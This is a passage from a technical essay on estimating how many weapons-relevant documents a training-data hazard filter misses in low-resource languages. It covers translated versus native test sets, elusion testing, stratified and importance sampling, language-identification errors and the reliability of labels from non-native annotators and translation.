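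Some developers have tried to replace the human reader with a language model. The HaloGuard team used one to reject translations that had softened a harmful request. In a trial with Amharic, it rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks, including manual review, had found accurate. The team switched this check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, so translations were checked least in the languages that models handle worst.

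Combining checks is better than relying on one. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), a study of the downsides of safety training for users of different languages, checked its translations with automatic scores, native speakers and back-translation. The automatic scores were similar across its six languages, and judging the back-translated answers instead of the originals hardly changed the averages, so bad translation is an unlikely explanation for the large differences the study found between languages. Another precaution that takes little work is to translate the test set twice, with different systems. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (Alanova, Minko and colleagues, 2026) did this for a detector of attacks on chatbots and found that the share of attacks it caught in Arabic depended noticeably on the translation system.

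### Whether translations resemble the corpus

Even a perfect translation of an English virology paper is a poor sample of what people write in Swahili. Suppose a share *w* of the Swahili target documents in the corpus resemble the translations in the test set, perhaps because they are themselves translations of English pages. The rest are native text. Recall in Swahili is then

$$R = w \cdot R_{\text{translated}} + (1 - w) \cdot R_{\text{native}}$$

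The paired test estimates only the recall on translations, which is 75% in the example. If *w* is 0.4, the translated documents contribute 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 to overall recall. The native documents contribute between 0, if the filter misses them all, and 0.60, if it catches them all. Overall recall in Swahili could therefore be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.90.

Translating more documents barely narrows this range. With 400 documents, the recall on translations has an error margin of about 4 points, which adds less than 2 points at each end of the range. With 4,000 documents, it would add about half a point. The other 60 points come from native text, which the test does not contain. If *w* were 0.9, the same result would put recall between 0.675 and 0.775, which is narrow enough to be useful. The test's usefulness therefore depends heavily on how much of a language's weapons-relevant text is translated,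 and nobody seems to have measured this.

It might be possible to measure how translated test sets differ from native text, because translated text, which linguists call translationese, carries traces of its origin. Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) report in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* that translators tend to use a narrower vocabulary, spell out what the original left implicit, and carry over grammatical patterns from the source language. They trained a simple classifier on features such as sentence length, punctuation and the order of parts of speech, leaving out the topic. On passages of about 2,000 tokens from the European Parliament, it told human translations from native text with over 99% accuracy in German, Spanish and Greek. In Pashto, with much less data and shorter passages from Wikipedia, accuracy was 87.5%.

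A developer could run a detector like this on the Swahili documents that its filter removed and count the translations. But this would overstate the share of translations if the filter catches them more easily than native text. Suppose 400 of 1,000 target documents are translations, and the filter's recall is 75% on translations and 25% on native text. It removes 300 translations and 150 native documents, so translations make up two thirds of the removed documents but only 40% of the target documents. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026) reports that how well detectors recognise machine translation depends on which system produced it, and that the differences are especially noticeable in Swahili.

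Having a language model write the test documents directly in Swahili doesn't avoid the problem. Valentini and colleagues found that text from two large models also resembled translated text, more strongly in other languages than in English.

A classifier's ability to distinguish translated text from text originally written in the language does not prove that a hazard filter treats them differently. The filter may respond to pathogen names and ignore sentence rhythm. Differences in content probably matter more. Moran and colleagues also collected privacy policies from the Spanish app store. Nearly all those from public-sector apps were in Spanish, while popular commercial apps mostly published theirs in English. The Spanish policies failed nearly three times as often as the English ones to disclose data that the app was seen sending (37.6% against 13.3%). The researchers attribute this to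 who publishes in Spanish, not to the language itself. For a hazard filter, the equivalent might be government reports, veterinary theses or old army manuals that have no English counterpart.

There is still a good argument for translated sets. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026), which looks for the parts of a language model that handle safety in several languages, used translated data because native text would have differed from the English in meaning, context and length. The researchers could not then have told whether a different result came from the language or the content. They also argue that their subject, which includes weapons manufacture, varies less between cultures than most. That is plausible for laboratory methods, which have to work the same way everywhere, but less so for the words forum users choose to discuss those methods without attracting attention.

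The argument is strong when the question is whether language alone affects the filter. But a developer may instead want to know how much weapons-relevant Swahili text is in its training data, and that depends partly on the differences in content that a translated test removes.

### Translated and native text in one study

Yao and colleagues tested both kinds of text, though not text about hazards. They sent 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages, to three commercial classifiers from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. Each classifier had to choose what the user wanted from 59 options and return a probability for each option. If the top probability was at least 0.9, the system would act alone, and otherwise it would pass the request to a person. For one request asking the time, OpenAI's model chose correctly in English, Swahili and Javanese, but with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52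 and 0.30, so the system would act alone only on the English version.

A hazard filter with one threshold for all languages could miss a Javanese document in the same way. Yao and colleagues counted only requests that the classifier classified correctly in both languages, to separate this effect from misclassification. The English version still cleared the threshold more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average, depending on the classifier. English had the higher rate in comparisons with all 50 other languages. The gap was about 2 points in Russian for all three classifiers, but reached 39 points in Tamil for one of them.

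The effect may be smaller for a filter with a low threshold. In a smaller sample with OpenAI's model, 35 languages fell detectably below English at a threshold of 0.95, but only 9 at 0.7. O'Brien and colleagues chose a threshold far below 0.7, although the scores are not directly comparable.

The 50 non-English versions were all translations. For native text, the team used 622 requests written by speakers of 16 African languages, along with human translations into English. The English version scored 25.0 to 33.4 points higher. The native set covers only African languages and has different requests and only 40 possible answers, so this result doesn't show that the translated test hid about two thirds of the problem. Using the translated set's results for individual languages makes the comparison fairer.

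| Gap in favour of English, in points | OpenAI | Microsoft | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated from English: average of 50 languages | 11.2 | 11.7 | 8.6 |
| Translated from English: Swahili | 25 | 30 | 22 |
| Translated from English: Amharic | 17 | 18 | 23 |
| Native: 16 African languages, human English versions | 28.5 | 33.4 | 25.0 |
| Native: five African languages, machine English versions | 17.6 | 32.1 | 13.3 |

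In Swahili and Amharic, the gap was already 17 to 30 points on translated requests, so much of the difference between the two headline results seems to come from the choice of languages. With OpenAI's model, the Swahili gap was even larger on translated requests (25 points) than on native ones (5.7 points). The study shows that an average over 50 languages can hide large gaps in a few of them, and that the gaps also occur in native text. It can't show how much harder native text is, because it never compares native and translated requests on the same task in the same language.

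Yao and colleagues also tried machine-translating every request into English before classifying it, which shrank the gap to between 0.8 and 1.4 points. These requests had started out in English, and in 18.4% of cases translation recovered the original wording, but the improvement remained without those cases. Translation also helped with native requests in five African languages, raising the share that Microsoft's classifier handled alone from 43% to 81%.

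Translation removed only part of the disadvantage. The team also gave each language its own threshold, chosen so that about 5% of the answers the system acted on would be wrong. With these thresholds, English led the average language by 17.3 to 18.9 points before translation and by 6.7 to 13.7 after it. The classifier apparently still lacked some of the information it needed.

A developer could apply the same remedy to a hazard filter by translating each document into English before filtering it. Translation would have to come before the keyword stage, so the developer would have to translate all the text in that language in the corpus. That is feasible for Swahili but expensive for Chinese. To check whether it is worth the cost, the developer could run a paired test, translating the 300 caught and 100 missed Swahili documents back into English and counting how many of the 100 the filter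 now catches. Because those documents were originally written in English, the result would probably be too optimistic for native text.

### When translated tests overstate or understate recall

A translated test set probably overstates recall more often than it understates it when the filter was built mainly from English material. Machine translation tends to leave rare terms, abbreviations and product codes unchanged, so an English keyword list can still match them. A translated paper also keeps the structure and emphasis of the English papers that the classifier learned from. If the developer trained the classifier on translations too, the test resembles the training data even more closely. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested a chatbot on harmful requests machine-translated into five languages and describes its results as a lower bound on the true gap between languages.

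The overstatement should be largest where native writers use words or formats that never appear in translations from English. These could be local names for chemicals, slang, Hindi typed in Latin letters, or sentences that mix two languages. The HaloGuard developers acknowledge that their translated training data contains no mixed-language sentences, so it only partly covers Hindi mixed with English. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in knowledge tests for language models, where translated questions were a good substitute for native ones on school subjects but a poor one on local facts. Test sets that would reveal the problem are rare. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) examined 20 safety datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French, and found that data reviewed by native speakers and not machine-translated was scarcest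 in the languages with fewer resources.

Translated test sets can also make the filter look worse than it is. Damaged, softened or truncated translations count as misses when they should not count at all. Scientists in many countries also write in their own language but keep the English or Latin technical terms, which a keyword list will match. If a translator replaces those terms with local equivalents that specialists seldom use, the filter may miss the translation of a paper whose native counterpart it would have caught. A translated test could easily overstate the miss rate in a language where machine translation is weak and scientists borrow their vocabulary from English.

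A developer could find out which error is larger without any weapons-relevant native text. It could collect ordinary Swahili papers on livestock disease, translate English papers on the same diseases into Swahili, and compare the filter's scores on the two sets. Any reader of Swahili could confirm that the topics match, and nobody would have to handle dangerous text. If the native papers scored much lower, the 75% from the paired test would be too optimistic for similar native documents. If the two sets scored about the same, the developer could reasonably assume, though not with certainty, that the filter catches at least half of the native target documents. With *w* at 0.4, that assumption would raise the lower limit on recall in Swahili from 0.30 to 0.60.

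## Sampling the real corpus when target documents are rare

A random sample of the corpus includes the native text that a translated test set leaves out, along with everything else a model would be trained on in that language, from veterinary theses to shopping pages. But target documents are so rare that an affordable sample will usually contain none. To separate this problem from that of labelling, suppose for now that someone labels every sampled document correctly.

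Lawyers have worked on the same problem for decades. In a large lawsuit, each side has to hand over the documents relevant to the other side's requests, often from a collection of millions. Software now does much of the sorting, and the other side and the judge want to know how many relevant documents it missed.

### The elusion test

Lawyers often use an elusion test to estimate how many relevant documents a search missed. They read a random sample of the documents the search rejected and count the relevant ones. They then multiply the relevant share of the sample by the number of rejected documents to estimate how many relevant ones the search missed, and calculate recall from that estimate and the number found. *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* (Oard and Webber, 2013) describes such a sample in the 1985 study of the train accident, where the lawyers judged documents that their own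 searches had not retrieved.

The same sample can imply quite different levels of recall, depending on how many relevant documents the review has already found. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, an article from an association of e-discovery specialists, gives an example with 100,000 unread documents. A sample of 383 contains 5 relevant ones, which implies that between 400 and 3,000 of the unread documents are relevant. If the review has already found 30,000 relevant documents, its recall is between 91% and 99%. If it has found 4,000, its recall is between 57% and 91%.

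Oard and Webber report that parties often read 2,399 documents, because a sample of that size measures any share to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. In one prominent case, the proposed protocol called for a confidence interval on the elusion rate but not on recall. An elusion interval that wide would be nearly useless for a hazard filter. In the invented language, two percentage points of the kept documents is about 200,000 documents, a thousand times as many as the filter missed.

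### When the sample contains no targets

The filter in the invented language kept 9,998,000 documents, of which 200 are targets. A random sample of 3,000 would contain 0.06 of them on average, so it would almost certainly be clean. To see what a clean sample rules out, suppose that a share *u* of the kept documents are targets. The chance that *n* random draws miss all of them is

$$(1-u)^n \approx e^{-nu}$$

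This chance falls to 5% when *nu* is about 3. So if a sample of *n* documents contains no targets, we can be 95% confident that the elusion rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

For a clean sample of 3,000, the upper bound is 0.1%, or about 10,000 missed documents. If the developer has also read all 2,000 removed documents and found 800 targets, recall could be as low as 800 out of 10,800, or about 7%. The table gives the chance of a clean sample for three filters that each caught 800 targets but missed different numbers.

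| Targets missed | Recall | Chance that a sample of 3,000 is clean |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80% | 94% |
| 2,000 | 29% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 7% | 5% |

A filter with 29% recall would produce a clean sample more often than not, so a developer can't conclude from a clean sample that the filter works.

To show that recall is at least 80%, the developer has to rule out more than 200 missed documents, which requires finding none in a sample of about 150,000. At a minute per document, reading the sample would take someone who knows both the language and the science around fifteen months of full-time work.

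Even this sample would probably contain targets. If the filter's recall is really 80%, 150,000 kept documents contain three targets on average, and the chance of finding none is only 5%. With three finds, the lower bound on recall is about 61%. The filter would need a recall of about 95% to have an even chance of passing with no finds. *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* (Dimm) makes this objection to the version of the test that some lawyers use, which accepts a search only if the sample contains no relevant documents. When the sample is just large enough to rule out recall below 70%, a search needs recall above 94% to be more likely to pass than fail.

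A developer whose filter fails will naturally improve it and test again, but each new test is another chance to pass by luck. Lawyers often add the missed documents to their search software's training data, resume the search, and draw a new sample, until one passes. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) points out that this procedure tends to stop at a lucky sample. The filter with 29% recall passes a test of 3,000 documents 55% of the time. If the changes between rounds make no difference, it has a 91% chance of passing at least one of three tests.

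Dimm's alternative fixes all the rounds in advance. The reviewer draws random documents from the whole collection until 25 of them are relevant, then checks how many of those 25 the search found. The search passes if it found at least 24 and fails if it found 14 or fewer. Otherwise, the reviewer continues to 50 relevant documents, then 100, 200 and 400, with new limits each time. Dimm chose the limits so that a search with recall below 70% passes at most 2.5% of the time, and one with recall above 80% fails at most 2.5% of the time. Testing a search with 95% recall takes about 34 relevant documents on average, compared with the 400 that lawyers usually collect to estimate recall to within five points.

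This is a large saving where relevant documents are common. If they make up 1% of a collection, finding the first 25 takes about 2,500 draws. In the invented language, where one document in 10,000 is a target, it takes about 250,000.

### Confidence intervals for recall

Estimates of recall from small samples also tend to be too high. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, gives the example of a search that returned 2,000 documents, 1,000 of them relevant, and missed 3,000 relevant ones among the 100,000 it rejected. Its true recall is 25%, but estimates from random samples of 100 documents from each group average 31%. This happens because the sample of rejected documents contains three relevant ones on average, but sometimes only one. About 5% of the time it contains none, and the estimate is 100%.

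The usual formula for a margin of error makes this worse. It calculates uncertainty from the variation within the sample. A sample with no relevant documents has no variation, so the formula gives a recall of 100% with a margin of error of zero. Webber simulated lawsuits in which between 0.3% and 11.5% of documents were relevant, and found that the formula's 95% confidence intervals contained the true recall only 86% of the time.

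Webber recommends another method, which works as follows.

1. For each pile, start from a standard statistical distribution (a beta-binomial with both parameters set to 0.5) that expresses little prior knowledge of how many relevant documents the pile contains.
2. Update each distribution with the sample from that pile.
3. Draw a plausible number of relevant documents for each pile, and calculate recall from the two numbers.
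4. Repeat this 40,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If the sample of rejected documents contained nothing relevant, set the upper end to 100%.

These intervals contained the true recall about 95% of the time. In the simulated lawsuits they averaged 28 percentage points wide, with about 3,200 labels for the rejected pile and 800 for the other. Webber found that assigning about 80% of the labels to rejected documents usually gives an interval close to the narrowest possible.

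The choice of method can change the confidence interval a lot. Webber recalculated the results of a 2009 competition between legal search systems, in which one system had an estimated recall of 86.5% on one search topic. The usual formula gave an interval of 83% to 90%, while the recommended method gave 62% to 88%. For the same system on another topic, the usual formula gave an upper limit of 107%.

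If a sample of 3,000 kept documents in the invented language contains no targets, Webber's method gives an interval from about 9% to 100%. Starting from a uniform distribution, which treats every possible number of targets as equally likely, lowers the bottom of the interval to about 6%, so the result depends partly on the starting assumption. Target documents in the invented language are 30 times rarer than relevant documents in the sparsest lawsuits Webber simulated, so the method may not perform as well here as it did in those simulations.

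### Stratified sampling

The developer usually knows something about each kept document before anyone reads it, namely the classifier's score. Documents just below the threshold are more likely to be targets than documents near zero. Stratified sampling uses this by dividing the kept documents into groups, called strata, and sampling each one separately. The estimated number of missed targets is

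$$\hat{M} = \sum_h N_h \frac{k_h}{n_h}$$

where stratum *h* contains *N* documents, of which someone has labelled *n* and found *k* targets.

A filter like the one O'Brien and colleagues built doesn't score documents with too few keywords. The developer would first have to run the classifier on all of these documents, which takes little effort for a single language because nobody has to read them.

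Suppose the developer of the filter for the invented language puts the 20,000 highest-scoring kept documents in one stratum and the remaining 9,978,000 in a second.

| | Documents | Labelled | Targets found | Estimated number missed | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring | 20,000 | 1,000 | 8 | 160 | about 290 |
| All others | 9,978,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | about 10,000 |

Estimated recall is 800 out of 960, or about 83%, which is close to the true 80%. A random sample of 4,000 kept documents would probably have contained no targets. But the lower bound on recall is still about 7%, because almost 10,000 targets could remain among the low-scoring documents. Labelling more of the highest-scoring documents does not help, since the lower bound would still be about 7% if the developer labelled all 20,000 and found exactly 160 targets.

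The developer can also divide the labels between the strata in different ways. Kumar and Raj (2016), in *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources*, compare dividing them equally, dividing them in proportion to the size of each stratum, and an optimal rule that gives the most precise estimate for a total of *n* labels:

$$n_h = n \, \frac{N_h \sigma_h}{\sum_k N_k \sigma_k}, \qquad \sigma_h = \sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$$

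where *p* is the share of targets in each stratum. In the example, with 40 of the 200 missed targets among the low-scoring documents, the rule assigns about 92% of the labels to that stratum. It is so large that even a tiny share of targets there contributes most of the uncertainty.

*p* is not known in advance, so the usual solution is to estimate it by labeling a small pilot sample from each stratum. A pilot sample of low-scoring documents will contain no targets, so the estimated *p* will be zero and the rule will assign no further labels to the stratum that most needs them. One remedy is to add an imaginary target and an imaginary harmless document to each pilot. If both pilots are the same size and neither contains a real target, the rule then assigns 99.8% of the remaining labels to the low-scoring documents, where annotators will almost certainly find no targets.

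### A proposal for moderation recall in the EU

That remedy comes from Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, which seeks to clarify a vague reporting duty in EU law. They argue that platforms should report precision, which reflects users' freedom of expression because each false alarm removes lawful speech, and recall, which reflects protection from discrimination. They add that the law must also respect a platform's freedom to conduct a business, so the number of labels matters legally as well as practically. To limit the number of labels, they propose stratified sampling using a classifier's scores.

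Wei and colleagues tested this on 1.7 million comments from news sites, using a deliberately crude filter of ten keywords. The filter classified nearly 95% of all comments correctly but caught only about a third of the toxic ones. Toxic comments made up 4.1% of what it let through. To estimate that share to within a fifth of its value, the best practical design needed about half as many labels as random sampling. The strata worked best when each contained the same number of comments. When toxic comments were rarer, adding more strata did not help.

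They then estimated how many personal attacks the moderators of six Reddit forums had removed. The table shows four of the forums. The label counts are the number of labels needed to estimate the share of attacks among visible comments to within a fifth of its value.

| Forum | Attacks among visible comments | Labels, random sampling | Labels, stratified | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
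| r/politics | 7.0% | 1,401 | 1,033 | 10% |
| r/pcmasterrace | 4.0% | 2,567 | 1,488 | 18% |
| r/wow | 4.3% | 2,455 | 2,078 | 15% |
| r/legaladvice | 1.5% | 7,591 | 5,027 | 84% |

The recall estimates are probably too high because the team counted every removed comment as a personal attack, since Reddit's records of removed comments are incomplete. The estimates are also less certain than the published intervals suggest. For r/politics, the team labelled 400 comments and reported the share of attacks to within about 8% of its value, but they calculated that getting within 20% takes 1,033 labels.

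Still, the study makes a good case that platforms could measure recall at a reasonable cost when violations make up a few percent of visible content. The number of labels needed for random sampling rises roughly in proportion to rarity. Wei and colleagues calculate that estimating a share of 0.1% to within a fifth of its true value takes about 96,000 labels. The elusion rate in the invented language is 50 times lower, so estimating it with the same relative precision would take millions of labels, and halving that number would not make the work affordable.

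### Importance sampling

Importance sampling goes further than strata and gives each document its own chance of selection, usually one that rises with its score. If *q(x)* is the chance of drawing document *x* and *p(x)* is the chance it would have had in a plain random draw, each target that turns up gets a weight of *p(x)/q(x)*. The estimated number of missed targets among *N* kept documents, from *n* draws, is

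$$\hat{M} = \frac{N}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i \, \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where *z* is 1 for a target and 0 for a harmless document. The weights undo the favouritism, since a document that was 100 times as likely to be drawn counts for a hundredth as much. A developer can also sample the whole corpus this way, including the removed documents, and estimate recall directly. The estimate is the total weight of the sampled targets that the filter removed, divided by the total weight of all the sampled targets.

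The estimate is correct on average, even if the scores are poor, but the developer gets only one estimate, and it can be far off. Suppose the developer makes 4,000 draws from the kept documents in the invented language, on average half from the 20,000 highest-scoring and half from the rest. Each target drawn from the highest-scoring documents then counts as 10 missed documents, and each one drawn from the rest counts as about 5,000. The rest contain 40 targets, so the developer has a 0.8% chance of drawing one. More than 99% of the time, the estimate will be around 160, below the true total of 200. Occasionally it will be over 5,000.

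*Low-Shot Validation* (Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues, 2021) used importance sampling to test image classifiers on rare categories. The method labels a small batch of images, estimates from those labels how likely an image with a given score is to belong to the category, and uses that estimate to choose the next batch. It matched competing methods' estimates of F1 with as few as a tenth of the labels. With plain random sampling, estimates of F1 for a single category typically varied by about 5.5 percentage points, even with 50,000 labelled images.

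To do this, the method starts with only the highest-scoring images, a few times as many as the classifier assigned to the category, and gradually widens the search. Poms and colleagues acknowledge that this can undersample images the classifier missed, but they accept it because the gain in precision far outweighed the error in their tests, where most members of a category scored high. For the invented language's filter, which removed 2,000 documents, the search would start with roughly the top 10,000 of ten million. Any native text the classifier fails to recognise would be outside those 10,000.

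Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine the two approaches. They divide the documents into strata, give each stratum labels in proportion to its size, and use importance sampling within it. Their estimator for an error rate is

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \sum_j w_j \, \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{k=1}^{n_j} z_{jk}\, \frac{p_j(x_{jk})}{q_j(x_{jk})}$$

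where *w* is each stratum's share of the whole. They measured how much each method reduced the average squared error compared with random sampling. A value of 2 means that random sampling would need about twice as many labels to do as well.

| Data | Error rate | Labels | Stratified | Importance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
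| Breast cancer records | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| A company's own data | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| The same company data | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |

The combination was usually the best of the three methods. It helped most when one of the other two did badly, as with the breast cancer records, where the scores were a poor guide and importance sampling did slightly worse than random sampling. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro prove that the combination can do worse than either method alone if the scores are too misleading.

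These savings don't show that about 17,000 labels, a ninth of the 150,000, would be enough for the invented language. They concern the typical error of an estimate, while the 150,000 labels are needed to rule out a bad filter. The rarest errors in the study were also more than 200 times as common as missed targets in the invented language.

### What the low-scoring documents could hide

All of these methods use the classifier's score to find missed targets. This works well in English, where missed documents often score just below the threshold. In a language that was rare in its training data, the classifier may give a paper on a dangerous pathogen the same score as a cooking recipe. Sampling near the threshold then finds only the targets that scored just below it, so estimated recall is highest in the languages where the filter recognizes the fewest targets.

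If the low-scoring documents in the example held 2,000 targets instead of 40, recall would be 27%. The sample of 3,000 from that stratum would still contain no targets 55% of the time, and the developer would then still estimate recall at 83%. The usual margin of error would also be misleading, putting recall between about 75% and 94%, because a stratum with no targets in its sample adds nothing to the margin.

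A second score can help if it misses different documents from the first. The developer could machine-translate the ten million documents into English and run the classifier again, or search for documents similar to native textbooks on microbiology. It would then put documents that score high on any measure into separate strata. Wei and colleagues note that a poor classifier can make such a sample less efficient but cannot bias it, because a person still labels the documents. There is therefore little harm in trying several scores. The documents that score low on every measure still form a large group, and the developer needs more labels or an assumption to limit how many target documents it might contain.

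Some assumptions are much easier to accept than others. "Low-scoring documents contain no targets" assumes that the filter works, which is what the test was supposed to find out. "Pages about shopping, sport and celebrities contain no targets" is more plausible, and a fluent reader with no scientific training can check whether the pages really are about those subjects. Suppose such a sort leaves 500,000 of the low-scoring documents, on subjects such as medicine, farming, engineering and the military. The rule of three now applies to 500,000 documents instead of 9,978,000. Taking the estimate of 160 for the highest-scoring documents as exact, a clean sample gives these lower bounds on recall:

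| Clean labels in the remainder | With no assumption | If only 500,000 documents could be targets |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 7% | 55% |
| 15,000 | 27% | 75% |
| 150,000 | 69% | 82% |

The right-hand column is only as reliable as the sorting of documents. For example, a chemistry recipe in the comments under a football report would end up in the pile that nobody samples.

Webber mentions two other kinds of assumption. We could measure how quickly relevant documents thin out towards lower scores and assume the trend continues through the rest of the collection, but Webber remarks that extending a curve from the top hundred documents to the top million "requires some courage". The alternative is capture–recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose a separate search finds 100 target documents and the filter had already removed 80 of them. If the search and the filter work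 independently, the filter's recall is about 80%. But if both rely on Latin species names, they will find and miss the same documents, and the overlap will make recall look better than it is.

### Which documents belong to the language

A sample can only represent the list it is drawn from, called the sampling frame. When measuring recall in one language, the frame is usually every document that a language identification program has labeled as that language. These programs make mistakes, which matter most for small languages.

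Suppose a corpus has 400 million English documents, and the program mislabels one in 1,000 of them as belonging to a small language that has only 100,000 documents. The frame then contains 500,000 documents, 80% of them English. If one document in 10,000 is a target in both languages, the frame has 40 targets in English and 10 in the small language. A filter that catches 39 of the English targets but only 2 of the others has a recall of 82% in the frame and 20% in the small language.

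Documents can also be missing from the frame because the program gives them the wrong language label or none. Weapons-relevant documents may be especially prone to this, because scientific papers often contain formulas, Latin names and English abstracts, and forum users may write in Latin letters or mix languages. If the invented language has another 300 target documents mislabeled as English, and the filter catches 90 of them, the filter's recall in that language is 890 out of 1,300, or 68%, but the estimate from the frame is still 80%.

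These are among the few errors that can be checked without an expert, because any fluent reader can say what language a page is in. The developer could have a fluent reader check the targets found so far and a sample of pages on which two language identification programs disagree. Those pages could form their own stratum. The developer also needs a rule for pages in more than one language, such as counting a page towards every language in which it has a full paragraph.

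Near-duplicate pages are common on the web. They do not bias a simple random sample of documents, since each draw still has the same chance of hitting a target. But they waste labels, and they reduce what a sample can show if the developer draws whole websites instead of single pages. Grouping the copies first lets one label cover a whole group. For example, 4 million of the kept documents might belong to large groups of copies, which someone clears by reading one page from each group. If a sample of 3,000 from the remaining 6 million or so then contains no targets, the developer can rule out more than about 6,000 missed targets, instead of 10,000. However, reading one page per group can miss targets if that page lacks weapons-relevant text that other copies contain.

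Copies can also distort tests of a retrained filter. If the developer retrains the filter on the targets it missed, the new version will catch other copies of the same pages. Testing it on those copies would show whether it has memorized them, but would give little evidence of how it handles new texts.

Finally, the developer has to decide how much each document counts. Wei and colleagues face the same choice with social media, where a platform could report recall over all visible posts or only over posts that users have flagged. They also suggest that counting views might suit Snapchat better than counting posts. Developers often repeat sources they consider high-quality, such as encyclopedias and scientific papers, several times during training. If the filter misses a paper that is repeated four times, that miss gets four times as much weight when the developer samples from the training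 text, repeats included, as when they sample from the list of documents.

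## Labels from people and models who are not native experts

The sampling calculations assumed that someone labels every document correctly. Most languages have too few native expert annotators for that, so a developer needs a substitute. An English-speaking expert can read machine translations, a fluent speaker without scientific training can answer simpler questions, or the two can work as a pair. An LLM judge can also label the documents.

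A labeller's sensitivity is the share of target documents that they label as targets, and their specificity is the share of harmless documents that they label as harmless. When targets are rare, false positives are much easier to correct than missed targets. Suppose a labeller with a specificity of 99% reads a random sample of 3,000 kept documents in the invented language. They will wrongly label about 30 as targets, although the sample probably contains none. Counting those 30 as targets would ruin the estimate, but a second labeller can check them in an hour or two. If the first labeller marks a real target as harmless, the mistake won't be corrected because nobody will look at that document again.

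Hardly anyone has measured sensitivity for weapons-relevant text in languages other than English. Most of the evidence comes from studies in which people or models label chatbot answers as harmful or acceptable, and these usually report only how often two labellers agree.

### What native expert review takes

A medical project gives an idea of what labeling by native experts requires. In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) used machine translation to build a medical dataset in 20 languages. For six of the languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, two people who knew both medicine and the language independently rated the accuracy, fluency and completeness of 300 samples in each. That made 3,600 readings, in a project with 50 authors from seven countries. The material also came mostly from public datasets, so the team could show it to anyone. The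 developer in the invented-language example might need 150,000 readings, from a much smaller pool of people, of text it would rather not share widely.

Native experts would also disagree with each other. Yang and colleagues allowed for this by counting two ratings on their five-point scale as agreement if both were low (1 or 2), both were 3, or both were high (4 or 5). There seem to be no published figures on how often biosecurity experts agree about weapons-relevant text, even in English. Without them, a substitute's score is hard to interpret. If two virologists agree on 85% of a set of borderline papers, a substitute that matches one of them 85% of the time is doing as well as a second virologist would. A developer could measure this agreement fairly cheaply by having three of its experts label the same few hundred English documents before work on other languages begins.

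### Agreement and chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two annotators read the same 1,000 documents and each marks 10 as targets, but only 2 documents are marked by both. They disagree about 16 documents, so they agree on 98.4%, even though each marked only 2 of the other's 10 targets.

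Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here *P<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement, and *P<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected if both annotators assigned labels at random, in the same proportions as before. In the example, *P<sub>e</sub>* is 0.99² + 0.01², or 98.02%, and kappa is about 0.19. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends this to any number of annotators by averaging agreement over all pairs.

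### Experts reading machine translations

The least disruptive option is to translate the sampled documents into English and give them to the developer's existing experts, who apply the same written definition they use for English text. If the developer runs an open translation model on its own computers, nobody new has to see the material, whereas a commercial service would receive every candidate document.

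Translating documents into English for an expert to label has the same weaknesses as translating test sets out of English. If the translation reads smoothly, the expert cannot tell that the translator dropped a sentence or turned a slang name for a chemical into an ordinary word. The document then looks harmless, and the expert has no reason to ask about it.

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) measured how much translation changes a label. The team studied AI agents that fetch web pages to answer harmful requests. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5, and scores of 3 or more counted as harmful. To check these labels, the team translated samples of the answers into English with NLLB, an open translation model, and had GPT-4o score them again with the same instructions. In the first experiment, the request was in the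 language shown. In the second, the request was in English and the agent had to answer in the language shown.

| Language | Answers | Same label | Harmless became harmful | Harmful became harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo, first experiment | 163 | 72.4% | 31 | 14 |
| Swahili, first experiment | 148 | 83.1% | 18 | 7 |
| Lao, first experiment | 75 | 82.7% | 10 | 3 |
| Haitian Creole, first experiment | 76 | 94.7% | 3 | 1 |
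| Igbo, second experiment | 169 | 85.8% | 20 | 4 |
| Swahili, second experiment | 171 | 90.1% | 8 | 9 |

If the labels on the original text were all correct, the Igbo result in the first experiment would give labelling through translation a sensitivity of 82% (62 of 76) and a specificity of 64% (56 of 87). But GPT-4o presumably reads English better than Igbo, so it may have misunderstood the original versions of some of the 31 answers it labelled harmful only after translation. No Igbo speaker labelled the answers, so the study doesn't show whether it did. For a hazard filter, the 14 answers labelled harmful only in the original are more worrying than these 31, because missing harmful text is worse than flagging harmless text.

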